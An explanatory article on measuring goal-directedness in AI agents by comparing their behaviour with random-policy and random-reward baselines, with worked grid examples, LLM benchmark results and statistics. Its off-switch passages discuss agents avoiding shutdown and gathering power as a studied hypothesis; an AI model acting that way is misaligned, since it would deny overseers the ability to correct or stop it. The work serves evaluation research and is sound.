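# Testing Goal-Directedness and Power-Seeking Against Random Policies and Random Rewards

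## Why apparent goals need a comparison with chance

Goal-directedness is how well the pursuit of a goal explains an agent's behaviour. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists all attribute goals to the agents they study, mainly because knowing an agent's goal helps predict what it will do. Goal-directedness matters for AI safety because several worries, such as that AI systems might resist being switched off or gather resources nobody meant them to have, assume that the systems pursue goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, observe that the field has no established method for deciding whether an AI system pursues goals.

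One family of methods compares the agent with chance. The tester works out how an agent with no goal, or with a random one, would behave in the same environment, and counts only the difference as evidence.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the running example of a mouse that starts at the centre of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can observe where the cheese is. If it reaches the cheese once, that is only weak evidence that it wanted the cheese, because a mouse that ignored the cheese and chose a direction at random would reach it half the time. Ten successes in ten trials are much stronger evidence, because a mouse choosing at random would achieve that in only about one in a thousand sets of ten trials.

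The same problem arises with current systems. Arghal and colleagues placed GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, in a text grid and told it to move to a goal square. Some grids held a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, one of which passed over a useless key, and the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

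These numbers suggest an attraction to keys, but each needs to be compared with the result expected by chance. On an open grid, one or two of the four possible moves from any cell shorten the distance to a given object, so an agent moving at random would often head toward the key anyway. An agent indifferent between the two routes would take the one with the key about half the time. As a control, Arghal and colleagues removed the key from the same grid, and the agent's paths with and without the key overlapped rather little. That is better evidence than the 67.3% alone. But the model's choices vary from run to run, so we would also need the overlap between two runs on an unchanged grid to tell how much of the difference is due to the key.

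### States, policies and rewards

Most work on this subject describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). A *state* is the situation at one moment (in the grid, the cell where the agent stands), and an *action* is something the agent can do there, such as moving up or left. For each state and action, the MDP gives the probability of every possible next state. In a simple grid these transitions are certain, so the agent always moves to the neighbouring cell, or stays where it is if a wall blocks the way. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

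A *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so even a small environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ of them, or a little over a million. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The usual model of aimless behaviour is the policy that gives every available action the same probability.

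A *reward function* assigns numbers to states, actions or transitions, and the numbers represent how good each is for some goal. The *discount rate*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its total is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. An *optimal policy* has an expected total at least as high as any other policy's, from every state. Each reward function has at least one optimal policy, and many have several.

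Engineers normally supply the reward function and let a learning algorithm look for a good policy. Someone testing for goals starts from the behaviour instead, without knowing the reward function or whether there is a meaningful one. For this reason, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a "rewardless" MDP, which has only states, actions and transitions, and consider what happens under many different reward functions.

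### Some reward function always fits

Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is never empty, so finding a reward function that fits an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent has a goal.

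For any deterministic policy, there is a reward function that makes it the only optimal policy. The reward is 0 when the agent takes the action the policy names and −1 when it takes any other. An agent that follows the policy collects a total of 0, and any departure makes the total negative because no positive reward can offset the loss. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) contains a general version of this construction. For any non-empty set of permitted actions in each state, there is a reward function whose optimal policies are exactly those that take only permitted actions.

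By this reasoning, a mouse that walks into a wall forever perfectly maximises a reward for walking into that wall. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the same point, drawing on an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah. A creature that only twitches is behaving ideally according to some utility function (which scores outcomes, much as a reward function does).

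An even simpler way to get a fit is to give every action in every state the same reward, which makes all policies optimal, including the uniformly random one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists this as one of three reasons why behaviour does not identify a reward function. Another is that rescaling the rewards leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. The third, which causes more trouble in practice, is that two quite different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal in the environment being tested. A mouse that always goes to the corner with the cheese may be after the cheese or the corner, and the tester has to move the cheese to find out.

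A reward function of this kind can make random behaviour optimal, but never the only optimal behaviour. For example, if playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then so is playing rock every time.

The made-to-order reward function merely restates the policy in another notation. It needs an entry for every state, and nobody could write it down without first knowing what the agent does. Restricting which reward functions count as goals helps somewhat. Suppose rewards attach only to states, and an agent can stay in either of two neighbouring states or walk back and forth between them. Turner and colleagues point out that, in an environment of this sort, no reward function makes walking back and forth uniquely optimal. If one state is better, the agent should stay there, and if both are equally good, staying put does just as well. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards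 Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, give special weight to reward functions that place rewards in only a few spots, to keep out convoluted ones. But a restricted class of goals will still fit many policies. A fit becomes informative once the tester knows how often behaviour produced without any goal would have fitted equally well.

### The intentional stance

Most measures of goal-directedness rest on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which goes back to *Intentional Systems* (1971). As *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes it, the observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. If such predictions succeed reliably, the thing is an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional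 stance*, 1988). Dennett considers the claim that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The claim correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett answers that the observer already knew this and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the stance added no predictive power. The reward function that rewards exactly what the agent does fails for the same reason.

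Dennett uses chess as an example where the intentional stance does improve prediction. A player usually has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. An observer who assumes that the player wants to win can rule out most of the legal moves, even without being able to predict the exact one. This is an improvement over guessing at random among the legal moves, so the example already involves a comparison with chance. MacDermott and colleagues quantify this comparison with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by assuming uniformly random actions.

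Researchers disagree about how objective such a score can be. Dennett holds that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is a matter of fact. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that a score reflects only how well a system fits the formal model a researcher has chosen for it. Some of the paper's examples are grids in which the test fails. If a grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that is searching for it looks the same as one wandering at random. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves like one that does not care. MEG is zero when the agent cannot affect the outcome, but the paper notes that no behaviour could score higher in that case, so a zero does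 not show that the mouse lacks the goal.

That seems right, and it means the tester must choose an environment where pursuing the goal and acting randomly lead to different results. Their worry about how finely to describe a goal is harder to address. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A comparison with chance cannot distinguish between descriptions that imply the same actions. The tester needs further environments where those descriptions imply different actions, and there is no limit to the number of descriptions one could try.

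### Two questions about chance

"What would have happened by chance?" can mean two things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The tester can use a *random-policy baseline* to check whether the behaviour differs from aimless behaviour, by comparing it with actions, policies or endings picked without regard to any goal. A *random-reward baseline* is used to check whether the behaviour differs from what pursuing an arbitrary goal would produce. The tester draws a reward function at random, finds an optimal or nearly optimal policy for it, looks at what that policy does, and repeats this many times.

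If a room contains a switch that permanently turns an agent off, an agent that moves at random will eventually press it. Consistently avoiding the switch for a long time therefore distinguishes an agent from random policies, but it may not distinguish the agent from those that optimize random rewards. An agent that has been switched off can do little to achieve most goals, so the optimal policies for most reward functions also avoid the switch. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for a range of environments. Avoidance is then some evidence that the agent pursues a goal, but very little evidence about which goal. In particular, it does not show that the agent values its own survival or wants power for its own sake. An agent that always walked straight to the switch would differ from both baselines, and the tester would have reason to suspect a quite specific goal.

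A difference from random policies also does not establish a goal by itself, because almost any regularity in behaviour will produce such a difference. A wind-up toy that always turns left behaves very differently from a random walker, yet few people would say it has a goal.

### The four-ending example

A very small environment is enough to show how the two baselines come apart. The agent makes at most two choices:

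| Where the agent is | What it can do | Where that leads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Go left | Ending L |
| Start | Go right | A second choice |
| Second choice | Take one of three exits | Ending R1, R2 or R3 |

Transitions are deterministic, and the episode stops when the agent reaches an ending. Only the ending earns a reward, so a reward function here is four numbers, one each for L, R1, R2 and R3. The discount rate is 1, so the extra step on the right doesn't reduce the reward. An optimal agent goes to the ending with the highest reward.

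There are six deterministic policies, two options at the start times three at the second choice. They produce only four outcomes, because the three policies that go left all finish at L and differ only in what they would have done at a junction they never reach. The layout is similar to, but simpler than, the environment that Turner and colleagues use to illustrate their theorems, in which the part on the right contains a copy of the part on the left and something more.

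Suppose the agent goes right and finishes at R2. Any reward function that gives R2 the highest reward fits this behaviour, but we could have found a fitting reward function just as easily if the agent had finished at L, R1 or R3. An agent that chooses its first move by tossing a fair coin goes right half the time. If an agent instead has a favourite ending, and each of the four is equally likely to be the favourite, it has a three-in-four chance of going right, because three of the endings are on that side. A habit of going right may therefore look unusual compared with random actions but ordinary compared with random goals.

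### The steps of a test

A test begins with choosing a baseline, which includes deciding how to draw the random policies or random rewards. In the four-ending example, picking an action at random at each choice gives a different expectation for L than picking one of the four endings at random.

Next the tester chooses a score, ideally before looking at the agent's behaviour. The score might be the share of runs in which the agent goes right, the reward it collects for a stated goal, or how accurately that goal predicts each of its moves. A tester who watches the agent finish at R2 and only then decides to score it on reaching R2 has fitted the goal to the behaviour, as Dennett's observer did with the lectern.

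The third step is to calculate what that score would be by chance. This can be done by hand for four endings, but larger environments require simulation.

The last step is to interpret the result. If the baseline often scores as high as the agent, the tester can't tell whether the agent has a goal, because an agent with a goal may also behave in ways that chance would match. If the baseline rarely scores that high, the tester can reject that baseline as an explanation. The tester still needs to compare the proposed goal with other goals, and with simple habits like the toy's habit of always turning left, to judge whether it is the right explanation.

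## Choosing the random policies and random rewards

### A new action each time, or one policy kept throughout

The simplest random agent picks uniformly at random from the available actions at every step. MacDermott and colleagues use this agent as the baseline for MEG.

For any goal, the tester can also calculate the probability of reaching it by taking a particular action now and acting at random afterwards. If the goal in the four-ending example is R2, this probability is 1/3 after going right and 0 after going left. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses this probability to train language models on maths problems. In a small test environment, always taking the action with the highest probability found the best sequence of actions.

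In uniform policy sampling (UPS), the tester instead draws one deterministic policy at the start, with every policy equally likely, and the agent follows it throughout. The tester does this by picking one action at random for each state.

If the agent never visits a state twice, the two procedures give the same probabilities, because every choice is a new draw. They differ when states recur. The mouse that chose a new direction at random in each trial had about one chance in a thousand of ten successes. Under UPS, the mouse faces just two situations, cheese on the left and cheese on the right, so there are four policies: always left, always right, towards the cheese, and away from it. As long as the cheese appears on both sides at least once, only one of the four reaches it every time, so the chance of ten successes is one in four, and more trials would not lower it.

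Consistency is strong evidence against step-by-step randomness but no evidence against UPS. To test UPS, the tester needs new situations rather than more trials in the same situation. Under UPS, the chance that the mouse finds the cheese in ten different mazes, each with a single choice between two directions, is again about one in a thousand.

The same thing happens with the switch that turns an agent off. Suppose the switch is at one end of a corridor, five steps to the agent's right. An agent that steps left or right at random will eventually reach it. Under UPS, the agent reaches it only if the policy assigns "right" to all five cells on the way, which has a probability of 1/32. Under the other 31 in 32 policies, the agent ends up moving back and forth between two cells or staying against the far wall, and never reaches the switch. Avoiding the switch forever is therefore ordinary under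 UPS, even though step-by-step randomness can't explain it.

UPS is the fairer comparison for a program that always does the same thing in the same situation, because the program would repeat itself whether or not it had a goal. A step-by-step baseline is more natural for a language model, because its choices usually vary between runs. A tester can also use both baselines.

A tester who cares only about where the agent finishes can ignore its actions and pick an ending at random, with equal probability for each. An ending with only one long route to it then counts as much as an ending with many routes. This makes sense if the agent can clearly reach any ending and the question is which it prefers. Otherwise the baseline is too generous, because it assumes that an agent without a goal could still reach any of them.

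All of these baselines depend on how the tester describes the environment. If the start of the four-ending example had two buttons that led left and one that led right, an agent pressing buttons at random would go left two-thirds of the time, although the possible outcomes would be the same. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) raises the same objection to measures of a problem's difficulty that rely on its search space. It proposes assigning a prior probability to each policy in a population and looking at how well policies of different complexity perform. A policy's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, which depends less on the choice of notation. If many simple policies do well in an environment, this approach counts it as easy, and success there would also be poor evidence that an agent has a goal.

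### Untrained neural networks

When the agent is a neural network, the tester can use an untrained network of the same design as a baseline, with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) set at random. Comparing the two helps show whether training produced the behaviour or the network's design would have produced it anyway.

Drawing weights uniformly does not draw policies uniformly. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many kinds of network and measured the complexity of the functions they computed. Nearly all the networks built with ReLU, a common component that replaces negative values with zero, computed simple, smoothly varying functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With some other components, such as tanh, the functions became much more complex as depth and weight size increased. Teney and colleagues compare this to drawing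 points uniformly in polar coordinates, which does not spread them uniformly over the plane.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) reports a similar bias in perceptrons, which are very simple networks. Perceptrons with random weights are biased towards functions that give most inputs the same answer. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that the output of random deep networks tends to stay the same even when the input changes a lot.

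An untrained network with two actions may therefore take the same action in most states. A UPS policy for a hundred states would take each action in about fifty of them. An agent that turns left nearly everywhere is extremely unusual under UPS but could be typical of untrained networks.

Untrained networks can also be good at a task. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) generated 10,000 random networks for each of several designs and ran each network for 20 episodes on five standard control problems. In one of these, CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Over 3% of the simplest networks did this well enough to count as solving the problem. An agent that chose each push by tossing a coin would soon drop the pole, so a tester who compared agents only with that baseline would overrate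 one that balances the pole.

The design mattered more in a problem where the agent has to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The best of 10,000 networks with the simplest design scored 0, while the best with two hidden layers scored 96.1, above the 90 needed to solve the problem. When Oller and colleagues added bias terms, which are constant inputs to each unit, the best score with two hidden layers fell to 74.2. The shape of the distribution they drew the weights from made almost no difference. A tester who uses random networks should therefore report the design above all.

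For language models this baseline is of little use, since an untrained one would hardly ever produce a legal move.

### Matching the baseline to the agent

An agent can differ from a random baseline for reasons unrelated to goals. In a matched baseline, the random agent shares some feature with the tested agent, so this feature cannot explain the difference between them.

The most basic feature to match is the set of legal actions. If a random chess player can move any piece to any square, an opponent will look purposeful just by knowing the rules. Restricting the random player to legal moves removes that explanation.

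A second possible explanation is a general preference for some actions. An agent that moves up 70% of the time, whatever its surroundings, will often reach a goal at the top of a grid. The tester can check this by comparing it with a random agent that also moves up 70% of the time, regardless of where it is. However, matching the agent's preferences can remove evidence of a goal, because the goal may have caused those preferences. If an agent in the four-ending example always goes right at the start, a baseline with the same frequencies at the start also always goes right, so the agent's first move no longer counts as evidence of a goal.

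The comparison also depends on how long each agent runs, because a random walker visits more places the longer it walks. An agent that runs for 500 steps has an unfair advantage over a random one that runs for 50. Giving both the same number of steps usually solves this, but it works less well when the length of the episode depends on the agent's behaviour. An agent that avoids the off switch will have longer episodes as a result, so matching on length would hide the effect the tester is looking for. It is then better to give both agents the same maximum number of steps and let the switch end the episode for either.

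The random policies should also be able to use the same information as the agent. The one-in-four chance for the mouse assumes that the random policies can depend on where the cheese is. If they couldn't, the only deterministic policies would be "always left" and "always right". Neither succeeds when the cheese changes sides, so the chance of ten successes would be zero, and the mouse would beat this baseline just because it can see. If the random policies also have memory and can depend on the trial number, every trial is a new situation with its own random action, and the chance drops from one in four back to about one in a thousand. The tester has to decide which of this information the real mouse could use.

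### A random control for language-model agents

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gives a detailed example of a control that matches the agents' legal actions. In the main version of the game, two agents are each responsible for a case with four options. Every option has a visible score, and one option in each case is secretly unsafe. Each agent first either answers a question about its own case for an immediate reward or pays to learn which option is unsafe in the other agent's case. An agent that pays can then post a warning. Finally, each agent picks an option for its own case, and the team succeeds only if both pick the highest-scoring safe option.

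The random control ignores the text but always gives a valid response. It answers the question or pays for information with equal probability. If it answers, it picks one of the four options at random. If it pays, it chooses evenly between staying silent and posting one of four warnings. It also makes its final choice at random from the four options.

These rules are simple enough for Malenfant to calculate the results exactly. The control pays for information 50% of the time and earns the immediate reward 12.5% of the time (1/2 × 1/4). The team succeeds 6.25% of the time, because both final choices must be right (1/4 × 1/4). Useful information passes from one agent to the other and leads to the right choice only 2.5% of the time (1/2 for paying × 1/5 for posting the right warning × 1/4 for the right final choice).

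The actual runs of the control were much noisier. Three runs, which also included some larger teams, had team success rates of 23.1%, 0.4% and 11.6%, averaging 11.7%. When Malenfant simulated the whole procedure 1,000 times, the average was 5.5%, and 95% of the simulated runs fell between 0 and 17.3%. The main results table lists the 11.7% beside the language models' results, but it is better to compare those results with the exact value.

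GPT-5.6 Sol achieved team success in every episode and Claude Opus 4.8 in 77.8%, far above chance. Nine of the eighteen models never achieved it, which puts them below the random control. They weren't necessarily behaving aimlessly, because the unsafe option in this version of the game always has the highest visible score, so an agent that always picks the highest score fails every time. Gemma 4B, for instance, had no team successes but earned the immediate reward 67.4% of the time, over five times the chance rate.

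For some other models, the control is not matched closely enough. Only 7.4% of Mistral NeMo 12B's answers were in a valid format, whereas the control never makes a formatting mistake, so the model could fall below chance without making worse choices. Differences in how often the model and the control pay for information can matter too. Gemma-2-2B paid 77.8% of the time. A control that paid equally often, but was otherwise the same, would pass on useful information in 3.9% of cases, compared with 2.5% for the standard control. The model did so in 9.2% of cases, so a difference remains, but it is smaller than with the standard control.

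The control also shows that a change in reward alone is not evidence that an agent is responding to the price of information. As the price rises from 0 to 0.35, the control's average reward falls from 0.11 to −0.06, even though it still pays exactly half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did respond to the price, paying 98.9% of the time when it was 0.15 and 4.4% of the time when it was 0.40.

### Where the random rewards go

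A tester building a random-reward baseline has to decide whether to put rewards on states, actions or transitions. Rewards on states suit goals about how things should be, such as being where the cheese is. They need the fewest numbers, ten for an environment with ten states, and they exclude some contrived goals, such as walking back and forth for its own sake. Rewards on actions can also express goals about how to behave, but they make it possible to construct a reward function to fit any policy. Rewards on transitions are the most general, since they can depend on the starting state, the action and the result. A deterministic environment with ten states and four actions has up to forty transitions to reward.

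This choice, together with the discount rate, determines how much the baseline differs from UPS. Suppose that every action in every state gets an independent reward from the same continuous distribution, and that γ is 0, so that only the immediate reward counts. The optimal policy then takes the best-rewarded action in each state, so every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal, as under UPS. Random rewards differ from UPS only when the agent has to consider what an action leads to.

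Even then, the environment needs some structure. Xu and Rivera tried environments with random transition probabilities, drew 10,000 reward functions, and found the optimal policy for each. The policies were spread roughly evenly, and the most common one appeared at most three times. The test is fairly coarse. With ten states and four actions, for example, there would be about a million policies, and 10,000 draws could easily miss moderate differences in how often each is optimal. But the result makes sense, because in such an environment no state offers much more choice than any other.

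### Uniform, sparse and simple rewards

In uniform reward sampling (URS), the tester draws every reward independently from a uniform distribution, such as −1 to 1, and then finds an optimal policy. The exact range doesn't matter because rescaling the rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal. URS is easy to carry out and describe, and exact ties between rewards practically never occur. But it produces goals unlike those people usually have in mind. Every transition is a little good or a little bad, with no pattern, whereas a mouse looking for cheese cares about one thing and is indifferent to nearly everything else.

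Xu and Rivera propose uniform sparsity sampling (USS) to get closer to goals of that kind. It works as follows:

1. Count the transitions (or states), N, and choose the number k that will carry a reward. For small environments, Xu and Rivera draw k uniformly between 1 and N. In a taxi-driving game with 500 states, they give rewards to 1% of the states.
2. Pick k of the transitions at random, without picking any of them twice.
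3. Draw a reward between −1 and 1 for each of these, and set the rest to zero or very close to it.
4. Find an optimal policy. To allow for imperfect agents, the tester can instead take a policy that falls short of the optimum by a randomly chosen margin.

The argument for USS is that an agent with few rewards has to plan further ahead to reach one, so its policy should look more like pursuing a distant goal. How sparse the rewards are depends on how the first step chooses k. If k is uniform between 1 and N, about half of the transitions carry a reward on average, so rewards are much less sparse than in a task where the only reward is a single piece of cheese.

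Sparse rewards also create ties, and how the tester breaks them can change the baseline. Suppose one of the four endings, chosen at random, gets a reward between −1 and 1, and the other three get zero. Half the time the reward is negative, and the agent only has to avoid that ending. If the bad ending is on the right, L ties with the two remaining endings on that side. A program that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list will go left in half of all draws if "left" is listed first, but in only one in eight if "right" is. Tiny random rewards on the other endings remove the ties, so the agent goes left in one in four draws. Xu and Rivera used near-zero rewards in the taxi game for this reason.

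Sparsity is a stand-in for simplicity, which a tester can also try to measure directly. Xu and Rivera describe a scheme by Orseau and colleagues that gives each goal a weight of 2^(−λl), where l is the length of its description and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, each extra bit of description halves the weight. A related proposal by Vanessa Kosoy uses Kolmogorov complexity. Such priors make elaborate made-to-order goals very unlikely, and they give more weight to some simple goals that sparsity misses. For example, "Stay on the white squares" is short, but it rewards half the squares on a chessboard. Counting rewards is cruder, but anyone can do it, whereas Kosoy's measure requires a search over all utility functions and all universal Turing machines, which nobody can carry out in full. Description lengths also depend on the language used.

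Xu and Rivera score a policy by how much more likely it is under one sampling procedure than under another. They also worry that UPS may be too easy to tell apart from USS to be a useful comparison for highly goal-directed policies. They suggest using either URS or uniform value sampling as an intermediate step between the two. In uniform value sampling, the tester draws a random value for each state (the total reward an optimal agent could expect from there), draws a reward function consistent with those values, and takes a policy that is optimal for it.

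### Chance in the four-ending example

This table shows what several of these baselines predict in the four-ending example. The last column gives the chance that an agent goes right in all ten runs.

| Baseline | Goes left | Reaches each right-hand ending | Right in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random action at each choice | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.1% |
| One policy drawn by UPS | 1/2 | 1/6 | 50% |
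| New random ending in each run | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5.6% |
| Optimal for random ending rewards, drawn once | 1/4 | 1/4 | 75% |
| Optimal for random transition rewards, drawn once | 19/64 | 15/64 | 70% |

With random actions, the agent goes left with probability 1/2 and reaches each of the three endings on the right with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. UPS gives the same probabilities for a single run, because three of the six policies go left and one leads to each ending on the right.

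If each ending's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, every ending is equally likely to have the highest reward. This holds for any distribution in which ties have probability zero, whether or not it is uniform. Turner and colleagues use the same symmetry in their theorems, where they consider all the ways to permute one set of rewards among the states (an orbit).

The last row uses URS on transitions, with rewards between −1 and 1. The agent also gets a reward for the move from the start to the second choice. This reward doesn't depend on the number of endings on the right, so it weakens their advantage. The chance of going left rises from 25% to about 30%.

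Suppose an agent goes right in 65% of a large number of runs. That is more often than an agent choosing its actions at random would, but less often than we would expect across many agents with random favourite endings. The claim that it goes right "more than chance" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester states the baseline, including where they placed the rewards and how they broke ties.

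## Calculating how often chance would give the same result

When an environment is too complicated to work out chance by hand, the tester simulates the random agents:

1. Draw N random agents from the chosen baseline.
2. Run each one under the same conditions as the tested agent, and score it in the same way.
3. Count how many of them score at least as high as the tested agent. Call this number b.
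4. Report p = (1 + b) / (1 + N).

If 19 out of 999 random agents do at least as well as the tested agent, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02.

Adding the ones includes the tested agent in the count. If that agent were another draw from the baseline, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 agents, so it would finish in the top 20 at most 2% of the time.

The more obvious formula, b/N, makes results look stronger than they are, and Phipson and Smyth (2010) calculate by how much in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 random agents, b/N is 0.05 or less if b is 0 or 1. An agent from the baseline has a 2/21 chance of this, so a tester who intends a 5% false positive rate gets one of 9.5%. The formula can also give p = 0, which implies that chance could never produce the behaviour, but no finite number of draws can show that. With the correct formula, the lowest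 possible p is 1/(N + 1), so a tester needs at least 999 random agents to report 0.001.

Using more random agents also makes p less noisy. If the true probability is 0.05, an estimate from 1,000 random agents will typically be off by about 0.007, and one from 10,000 by about 0.002. But this only improves the estimate of what chance does, so the tester has to run the tested agent more to learn more about it.

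A p-value of 0.02 means that an agent from this baseline would score at least this high 2% of the time. It is not the probability that the agent is aimless, which also depends on how plausible aimlessness was before the test and how often agents with goals score this high.

### Effect size and independent trials

A tiny difference can have a small p-value. An agent that goes right in 5,200 of 10,000 runs has a p-value of about 0.00003 against a coin-tosser, but it goes right only two percentage points more often. An agent that goes right in ten runs out of ten has a larger p-value, about 0.001, and a difference of 50 percentage points. The tester should report the size of the difference (the effect size) along with the p-value.

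The tester should also give a range for how often the agent goes right, because ten runs give only a rough estimate. For an agent that went right in all ten runs, the 95% confidence interval is 69% to 100%. For the agent with 10,000 runs, it is 51% to 53%.

All these figures assume the trials are independent. A program that always does the same thing in the same situation provides one observation, even if the tester runs it a thousand times. If a language model can see its first answer earlier in the conversation, it may repeat it, so counting conversations is safer than counting answers. For conclusions about language models in general, even a hundred conversations with one model count as only one observation.

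### Ten environments and two baselines

Now take ten separate environments, each shaped like the four-ending example but with its own endings. The agent goes right in all ten.

Random actions do this with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. Uniformly sampled policies do it with the same probability because no situation occurs twice. Policies that are optimal for randomly chosen ending rewards, with new rewards drawn for each environment, do it with probability (3/4)¹⁰, or about 0.056.

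By the common standard of 0.05, the tester can reject random actions as an explanation, but not random rewards. The agent could well be pursuing goals that are not specifically about the right-hand side. To get the probability under random rewards below 0.01, the agent would have to go right in 17 out of 17 environments.

This calculation draws new rewards for each environment. If all ten environments had the same endings and rewards, the probability would be 3/4, the same as for ten runs of a single environment.

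The test can also miss an agent that has goals. To reject random actions at the 0.05 level, the tester needs at least nine right turns, because an agent that tosses a coin gets eight or more with probability 0.055. An agent that pursued a new random goal in each environment would get nine or ten only 24% of the time. This percentage is the test's *power*, the probability that it detects goals in an agent that has them. With 23 environments, the power would be about 80%.

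### Choosing the goal after seeing the behaviour

Suppose the agent plays three episodes in a single four-ending environment and finishes at R2 every time. An agent choosing at random at each step reaches R2 with probability 1/6, so it would reach R2 in all three episodes with probability 1/216, or about 0.005.

That number is right if the tester named R2 in advance. A tester who noticed the pattern afterwards would have noticed three visits to L, to R1 or to R3 just as readily. The probability that a random agent finishes at the same ending all three times is 1/8 for L plus 1/216 for each of the other three, or 30/216 (about 0.14). That is thirty times as high, so the result is no longer remarkable.

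Most of the 0.14 comes from L, which the random agent reaches half the time. The tester could reasonably reply that three visits to L would have been less impressive, and that goals should therefore be ranked by how unlikely success was. Then only three visits to the same R goal (R1, R2 or R3) are as surprising as what the agent did, and the probability is 3/216, or about 0.014. Either rule is fine if the tester chooses it before looking at the results. A rougher method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the original p-value by the number of goals considered, which gives 4/216, or about 0.019.

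When the search is more complicated, the tester can apply the same search to the random agents. If a program searched for the goal that best fits the tested agent, it should do the same for each random agent, and the tester should compare the best scores. This works however long the search was. If the search allows made-to-order reward functions, for example, every random agent will also get a perfect fit, so b equals N and p is 1. An automated judge that sometimes reports goals that aren't there should score the random agents too, and a tester who picks the tested agent's most striking result from several test games should do the same for each random agent.

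The other remedy is to choose the goal from one set of data and test it in new environments. The tester has to describe the goal in a way that applies to those environments, such as "the blue square" rather than "R2". Three more successes would then have a 1/216 probability by chance, with no correction needed for how the goal was chosen. New episodes in the old environment are enough only with a step-by-step baseline.

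The choice between the two formulas for p also starts to matter in large searches. In Phipson and Smyth's genetics example, researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws each. Even if none of the genes has any effect, b/N will be exactly zero for about 30 of them, and corrections that multiply p-values leave those zeros unchanged. A program that checked thousands of possible goals would have the same problem.

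### Random consumers

Economists have worked on this problem for decades, because they also infer people's preferences from their behavior. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker argued that consumers don't have to be rational to buy less of something when its price rises, even though this pattern seems to show rational choice. As Peck (2004) explains, Becker considered consumers who repeat their past choices and consumers who choose at random, and found that demand falls as price rises in both cases.

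A household that spends a random part of its $10 budget on apples spends $5 on average. That buys half a crate when a crate costs $10, and a whole crate when the price falls to $5. The household responds to the price only because its budget limits what it can afford. The blog Fresh Economic Thinking quotes Becker's conclusion that the main evidence for rational households is equally good evidence for irrational ones.

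The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) is a more demanding test. If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, the choice reveals that they like the first at least as much. Such comparisons can form chains across many purchases. GARP requires that if the choices reveal, directly or through a chain, that the consumer likes X at least as much as Y, then the consumer never buys Y when X would have cost strictly less. Afriat's theorem shows that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function that always favours having more explains them all. Without the condition that the function favours having more, a utility function could explain any set of choices, because a consumer who was indifferent to everything could choose anything.

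For example, a consumer has $12 to spend on each of two days. On Monday apples cost $1 and bread costs $2, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped. The consumer buys 2 apples and 5 loaves on Monday, then 5 apples and 2 loaves on Tuesday. Each purchase costs $12, but on either day the other day's bundle would have cost only $9. Monday's choice shows that the consumer likes Monday's bundle at least as much as Tuesday's, but on Tuesday the consumer passed it up even though it was cheaper, which violates GARP.

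A consumer fails this test by spending less than $4 on apples on Monday, when they are cheap, and less than $4 on bread on Tuesday. If the consumer divides the money uniformly at random, each of these has a probability of 1/3, so both happen with probability 1/9. A random consumer therefore passes eight times out of nine, which means that passing is almost no evidence of a goal.

*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced this calculation for GARP. The researcher simulates many consumers who choose at random from the same budgets, and the power of the test is the share of them who violate GARP. More budgets usually increase the power, because any two can reveal a contradiction, and 25 budgets form 300 pairs. The budgets also have to cross, so that each allows something the other doesn't. If prices stay the same and only income grows, even a random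 consumer can't violate GARP. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) mentions this as a weakness of tests on annual household data, where incomes tend to rise and relative prices don't change much.

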